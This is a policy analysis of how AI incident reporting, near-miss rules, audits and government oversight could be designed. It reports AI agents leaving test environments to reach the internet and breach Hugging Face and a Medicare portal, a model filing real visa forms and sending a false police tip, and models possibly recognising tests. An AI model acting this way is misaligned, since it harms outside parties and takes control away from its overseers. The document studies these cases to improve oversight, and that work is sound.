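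Near misses reach the AI Office only through reports on serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these reports should eventually include related patterns that the developer's monitoring has picked up, such as data on near misses, but the first report can leave them out. OpenAI would therefore not have had to tell the AI Office about the warning signs from May until after the break-in, which those signs might have helped prevent.

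The European Commission has given frontier developers less guidance on incident reporting than it has given other companies. Its draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), cover high-risk AI systems but not the separate duty on frontier developers.

### Control incidents

The American federal guidance of October 2026 instead defines incidents by whether the agent stayed within its limits. NIST, NSA and CISA count a control incident whether it happens in training, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects no one outside the company. The agent must have acted without instructions, so the guidance excludes cases where an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

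The Hugging Face breach clearly fits these definitions, and so do the warning signs from May, when agents broke a limit by reaching the internet. A developer applying the definitions would have had something to report more than six weeks before the breach.

A control incident can happen without hacking. In 2026, Anthropic told a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy did not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them, Hoefer reports. Nobody was hurt and the department's systems were never compromised, so SB 53 would not require a report. But the model had left a test and entered a real government process, and another model might do the same with a form that has consequences.

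The federal definition covers only "significant" actions and leaves a common severity scale to future work. So if an agent opens a forbidden web page 1,000 times in one test, one developer might report a single incident, another 1,000 and a third none. Engineers could still learn from these reports, but statisticians could not use the counts to compare companies.

The guidance could still become binding. California and New York both let a developer comply with their reporting rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state has approved it as at least as strict. A developer that chose this option but didn't follow the document would break state law. Either state could try to approve the federal guidance if it judged the guidance strict enough.

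### The case for near misses and the case against

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 argues that existing rules in American states and the EU let important failures go unreported. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
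4. Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would together change the trigger to cover agents that reach the internet during an internal test and do no damage there, as OpenAI's did in May. Identifying agents would also help with deadlines, because a developer cannot report an attack until someone works out that its model was involved. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose agents it had stopped.

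The Frontier Model Forum warned in May 2026 that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones. Vague definitions would also lead companies to report different things, making the data hard to compare. The Forum therefore prefers precise triggers for compulsory reports and voluntary channels for near misses.

The worry about volume is reasonable. If a law had required Anthropic to report every sign of internet access in its test transcripts, officials would have had to search millions of them for just four serious incidents. But Anthropic sorted them itself, and a law could require developers to do the same before reporting.

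The Forum's preference for voluntary channels is harder to defend after the events of 2026. Its members already had such a channel in May, when OpenAI staff saw the agents' messages, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it to send a warning. A company will not voluntarily report a near miss that it does not recognise as important, and OpenAI's security staff did not understand what the messages meant.

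A precise trigger can also be a broad one. LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would make four things reportable whether or not any harm follows:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or altering or stealing them
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

Developers can observe each of these events, so companies will probably apply the rule more consistently than one that requires them to estimate a change in catastrophic risk. This addresses the Forum's complaint about vagueness, but not its complaint about volume. The list may still miss some events, such as Anthropic's visa forms case, in which the model strayed from its task after a page failed to load but may not have bypassed any control. LawAI would cover such cases with an extra duty to report near misses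 and anything else the developer considers important for public safety.

LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold. Public data does not show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above that threshold. And Cal OES could add new kinds of incident by regulation, without needing a new law.

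California is already considering changes. OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). LawAI's proposals respond to an executive order that calls for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the Hugging Face breach. In December, Wolffe reported that the governor planned another order so that agencies could prepare for new AI laws before the laws pass (*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

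### How common near misses are

Supporters of near-miss reporting often argue that near misses are far more common than accidents and so offer more to learn from. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful incident. If that ratio held for AI, a developer with three harmful incidents a year would also have 900 near misses to report.

Estimates of how many near misses occur for each serious injury have a long history and weak support. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, wrote that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. His original records have not survived, so nobody can check how he counted the harmless accidents. In 1969 another safety specialist, Frank Bird, estimated 600 near misses for every serious injury. He took his figures for injuries and property damage from company records, but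 he based his count of near misses on interviews with workers.

The ratio also depends on what people count. Wei and Heim cite hospital studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury, 18% caused minor injury and 82% caused none. That is between four and five harmless events for each injury, or more than 80 for each serious injury. A 2000 review of near-miss reporting by Paul Barach and Stephen Small in the *British Medical Journal* put the ratio anywhere from 3 to 300, which is too wide a range to help an agency plan how many staff it needs.

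Nobody has measured the ratio for frontier AI, and it would change with every new model and test. Even a reliable ratio would not show that small failures and disasters have the same causes. At BP's Texas City refinery, a low rate of personal injuries gave a misleading impression of safety before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Slips and falls had little to do with the pressure and overflow that caused the explosion. The most useful near misses are those that could have ended in disaster, so a rule should select those instead of collecting as many as possible.

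### What a two-tier rule gains

The choice of trigger affects both how many warnings officials receive and how much they have to read. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose frontier developers record 10,000 anomalies a year, and 20 of them are warnings of a serious failure. Under a broad rule, developers report 2,000 anomalies, including 18 of the warnings. Only 0.9% of the reports are warnings, and at four hours each, officials need 8,000 hours to read them all. Under a rule that covers only anomalies that cause harm, developers send five reports, one of which is a warning. Officials can read these in 20 hours, but they miss the other 19 warnings.

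A two-tier rule divides the same 2,000 anomalies by how urgent they look. Developers promptly send a full report on any event from a short list like LawAI's. Suppose 60 events qualify, including 14 of the warnings, and officials spend four hours on each report. Developers enter the other 1,940 in a regular log, with a few standard facts about each. Officials spend six minutes on each entry, then choose 100 to review for four hours each, and find three of the remaining four warnings.

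| Rule | Full reviews | Warnings found | Staff hours | Hours per warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2,000 | 18 | 8,000 | 444 |
| Harm only | 5 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Two-tier | 160 | 17 | 834 | 49 |

The two-tier rule finds nearly as many warnings with about a tenth of the work. Its log also gives statisticians a more consistent count than either of the other rules does.

Cost alone is a poor argument against the broad rule, though, because eight thousand hours is about five full-time staff, which a government could easily afford to prevent a serious failure. A better argument is that people who read 110 unimportant reports for every important one may start to skim. If they recognised only half of the 18 warnings, the broad rule would yield nine, barely half as many as the two-tier rule.

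The result depends on how many of the warnings the short list captures. If it captured only six, and the log review still found three quarters of the rest, the total found would fall only from 17 to 15. But nine of those 15 would come from the log, and they might come too late. With a log due every three months, officials would receive an entry six weeks after it was made, on average, which is roughly the time between OpenAI's first warning signs and the breach. A weekly log would take developers little extra work, since software could fill in most of it.

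### Detection, notification and publication

Delays can arise in noticing an event, telling the people who need to know, and publishing an account. The state laws and the EU's rules set deadlines mainly for the second step, but the other two often take up most of the time.

In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Even if New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, it would have brought the notice forward by a week or two at most, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. Anthropic notified the State Department about the visa forms in October, more than four months after the first submissions in May.

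In a similar case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the part of that three-month delay after OpenAI noticed the breach.

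Such deadlines can even reward a company for not looking for incidents, because the clock starts only when it finds one. LawAI would therefore add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. For example, a regulator could require developers to check an agent's logs within a week of each test if the agent might have had internet access. Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have found the false tip while the police could still have been acting on it.

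Reporting rules also need to define discovery carefully, because deadlines can depend on it. OpenAI says it discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, but the account from Reuters' sources allows a date as early as 16 July. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach, starting when they become aware of their model's involvement. The deadline would have been 25 July on OpenAI's account, but could have been as early as 21 July on the sources' account. If the breach had counted as reportable in California, the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August on OpenAI's account, or as early as 31 July on the other.

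The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if developers are expected to have found the cause by then. Regulators can address this by asking for less at first. The EU's Code lets a developer send an incomplete report that records what is missing, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies with high-risk AI systems can also start with an incomplete report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. California and New York allow, but do not require, developers to amend their first report when they learn more.

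A first notice needs to cover only what the agent did, when, which systems it reached and whether it is still active. The owners of those systems should receive it within hours, and the government within a few days. The public can usually wait until the owners have cut off the agent's access, but should not have to wait for a full explanation.

Officials would also need to know when each step happened. SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date of the incident but not the date on which the developer discovered it. Cal OES could not tell from the required facts alone whether a developer had met the 15-day deadline.

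## How to tell whether a report is accurate and complete

Even if California's form asked when a developer discovered an incident, Cal OES would have to take the developer's word for the date. Most safety reporting has this weakness, because readers see only a conclusion and a summary of the tests, while the developer keeps the logs.

Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent erased no databases in testing. The report could fail in four ways:

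| How the report fails | What really happened | Checks most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The agent erased two databases, and the people who wrote the report knew | Penalties, whistleblowers and preserved logs |
| Omission | The report describes ten tests and leaves out an eleventh, in which the agent erased a database | Whistleblowers, and an outside audit that starts from a full list of tests |
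| Weak test, honestly reported | The developer ran the agent only 100 times, too few to show a rare fault | Repeated tests by outsiders |
| Failure nobody noticed | The agent erased a database in a run that nobody read | Preserved logs and independent investigation |

A fine for lying doesn't prevent errors caused by a weak test or an unnoticed failure, because the developer believes what it wrote. Whistleblowers can't expose an unnoticed failure either, since no employee knows about it.

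Repeating a test helps to find rare faults. If an agent erases a database once in every 1,000 runs, 100 runs have a 90% chance of missing the fault, while 3,000 runs have only a 5% chance. But repetition doesn't help if the agent recognises the test and behaves well each time, in which case outsiders need to design a different test.

Logs let investigators answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. Anthropic found its fourth break-in months later because it had kept the transcripts. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full versions of documents they redact, but not the logs those documents are based on.

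### A survey with a missing answer

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 show what an outside reader can catch. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy to show the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold.

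Five of them had at first given a different answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, where it said that it had followed up with the five and that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR learned this from private correspondence, so a member of the public could not have caught the error.

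The survey was also a weak test. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without trouble. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

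For this review, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement that included the survey questions and an internal review of the report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer, so it dropped that criticism in an updated review. It published both versions.

An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), led to more changes. It covers the danger that the same model might secretly undermine people's work. METR read the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones, most of which concerned gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. METR kept its larger objections, including that the report relied on a small survey and that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests.

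OpenAI has also let METR test its internal monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities during the pilot.

### Late, missing and disputed system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Critics called the card sparse. Google said it had treated the release as experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on labels the developers chose, and people were already using the models.

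In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated as high-risk for cyberattacks, without the protections against misalignment that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require these protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. An auditor could check what the model could do, but would struggle to enforce a commitment that can reasonably be read in two ways.

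System cards can also make outside testing sound more conclusive than it was. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and said the findings of external testing were consistent with this assessment. METR (2026) had tested the model on five tasks over ten working days, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's summary might think METR had checked more than it had.

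With much more access, METR assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The next system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, included observations that METR had made on 23 September. When METR (2026) published them separately in November, it directed readers to a newer assessment based on "much more internal information". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also objected to the card's treatment of autonomy in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and headed one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

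METR (2026) had been more explicit about the limits of its June evaluation of Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and said the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Weak tests should be reported this way so that readers know not to treat the results as proof of safety.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misrepresenting whether they follow their safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. This exemption would probably cover an honest miscount like the one in Anthropic's survey.

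In California, a false statement can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. If officials caught one lie in ten, the average fine per lie would be at most $100,000, which is unlikely to deter a large developer by itself. In New York, false statements carry the same penalties as missing reports.

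Detecting a lie in a report often depends on an employee speaking up. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a danger, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

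Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

These protections have gaps. An engineer outside the safety team who sees agents leave their test environment may not count as a protected employee. Even a member of the safety team might doubt that the escape posed a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. California's general employment law protects other workers who report a suspected legal violation, but a dangerous event may not break any law. Neither law gives an employee a clear right to go to a journalist.

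The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law. That law covers current employees, former employees and contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It is broader than SB 53 in these respects, but it does not require an anonymous reporting channel.

### The accord's deadlines

The White House has promised outside checks through a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported doubts about the accord's enforcement before its text was public. The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The companies and the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control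 Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the meeting, as calling the accord "nonbinding" and saying the meeting "adds heft" to it.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new deadlines:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
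- **By 31 January 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement as saying that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible aim after the break-ins of 2026, but the timetable is odd because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors might check. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company met a very low standard.

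A company could meet the first deadline by signing an audit contract on December 31 because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Illinois's rule starts later but is stricter, requiring yearly audits from 2028.

### Whether the government can check

Someone in government must also be able to judge what developers and auditors send. Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives safety reports needs security, technical competence, the capacity to act, and independence. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

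*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

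Developers already give CAISSI access to models before release, so it needs to protect their secrets. The Associated Press story does not describe any leak, but an informal reporting line makes it harder for a developer to know which officials will see its test results and who would be responsible if the results leaked.

*Technical competence.* CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and it has lost staff. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. The government needs its own testers partly because developers can exaggerate as well as conceal. Horowitz, an expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, says companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

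CAISSI evaluates models under voluntary agreements, so it depends on others to act on a bad result. That dependence is the best argument for the new arrangement, which brings the centre closer to the president. Supporters told the Associated Press that the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

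*Independence.* Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. CAISSI is poorly placed to resist such pressure. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

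The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, and its statement did not address the worry about independence. In the statement, it said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while the centre publishes nothing. CAISSI therefore falls short on independence and probably on competence, although the move could improve its capacity to act. Publishing a short version of every evaluation on a fixed schedule would help with independence without moving anyone back.

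### What auditors need

Developers object that audits are expensive, can leak secrets and lack agreed standards. Cost is the weakest of these objections for large companies. Ten specialists at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.025% for one earning $20 billion.

Leaks are a more serious concern, but METR's work suggests ways to limit them. In its sabotage review, METR read the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and told readers they had little influence on its conclusions. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face breach. Working on site means fewer copies of confidential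 material leave the building.

Without agreed standards, two competent auditors could disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. But auditors can still establish many useful facts, such as whether a test took place, whether the report left out any other tests, when staff first saw a warning, and how many of the 16 employees answered the question.

Critics worry that unverified reports give false reassurance, and a poor audit can make this worse. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous. A good auditor catches seven and clears the other 93, of which three (about 3%) are dangerous. A poor auditor catches one and clears 99, of which nine (about 9%) are dangerous. If customers can't tell the auditors apart, they may trust both certificates equally and take too few precautions with models the poor auditor cleared.

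How well an outside reviewer can check a report depends largely on the reviewer's access. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so it could test the argument but not find evidence that the report left out. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An auditor should also receive a list of every test, including abandoned ones, choose which logs to read, and be able to interview staff without a manager present.

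The developer should not control what the auditor publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews by METR staff of its February and August reports, but not their November review of automated research. It never used this veto, and it let METR say publicly that the reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports were under way, so people could have noticed a veto of those. The November review had a better rule, under which Anthropic could redact non-public information but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

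How auditors are paid matters too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a 2013 study, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Rechecking a judgment about an AI model is also harder than remeasuring a factory's emissions.

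Each company under the accord will hire its own auditors, much as in the old Gujarat system. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic without pay, which removes one conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access and may soften criticism to be invited back. Anthropic's trust could choose reviewers more independently of management, but thezvi noted that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August report.

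A better system would charge every large developer a levy and have a public body assign the auditors. Each auditor would be appointed for several years at a fixed fee, so that it could not lose the contract over a critical finding. A second team could recheck one audit in five. Auditors should also be barred from selling other services to the developers they audit, because a firm hoping for a $20 million consulting contract has a reason to be lenient in a $5 million audit.
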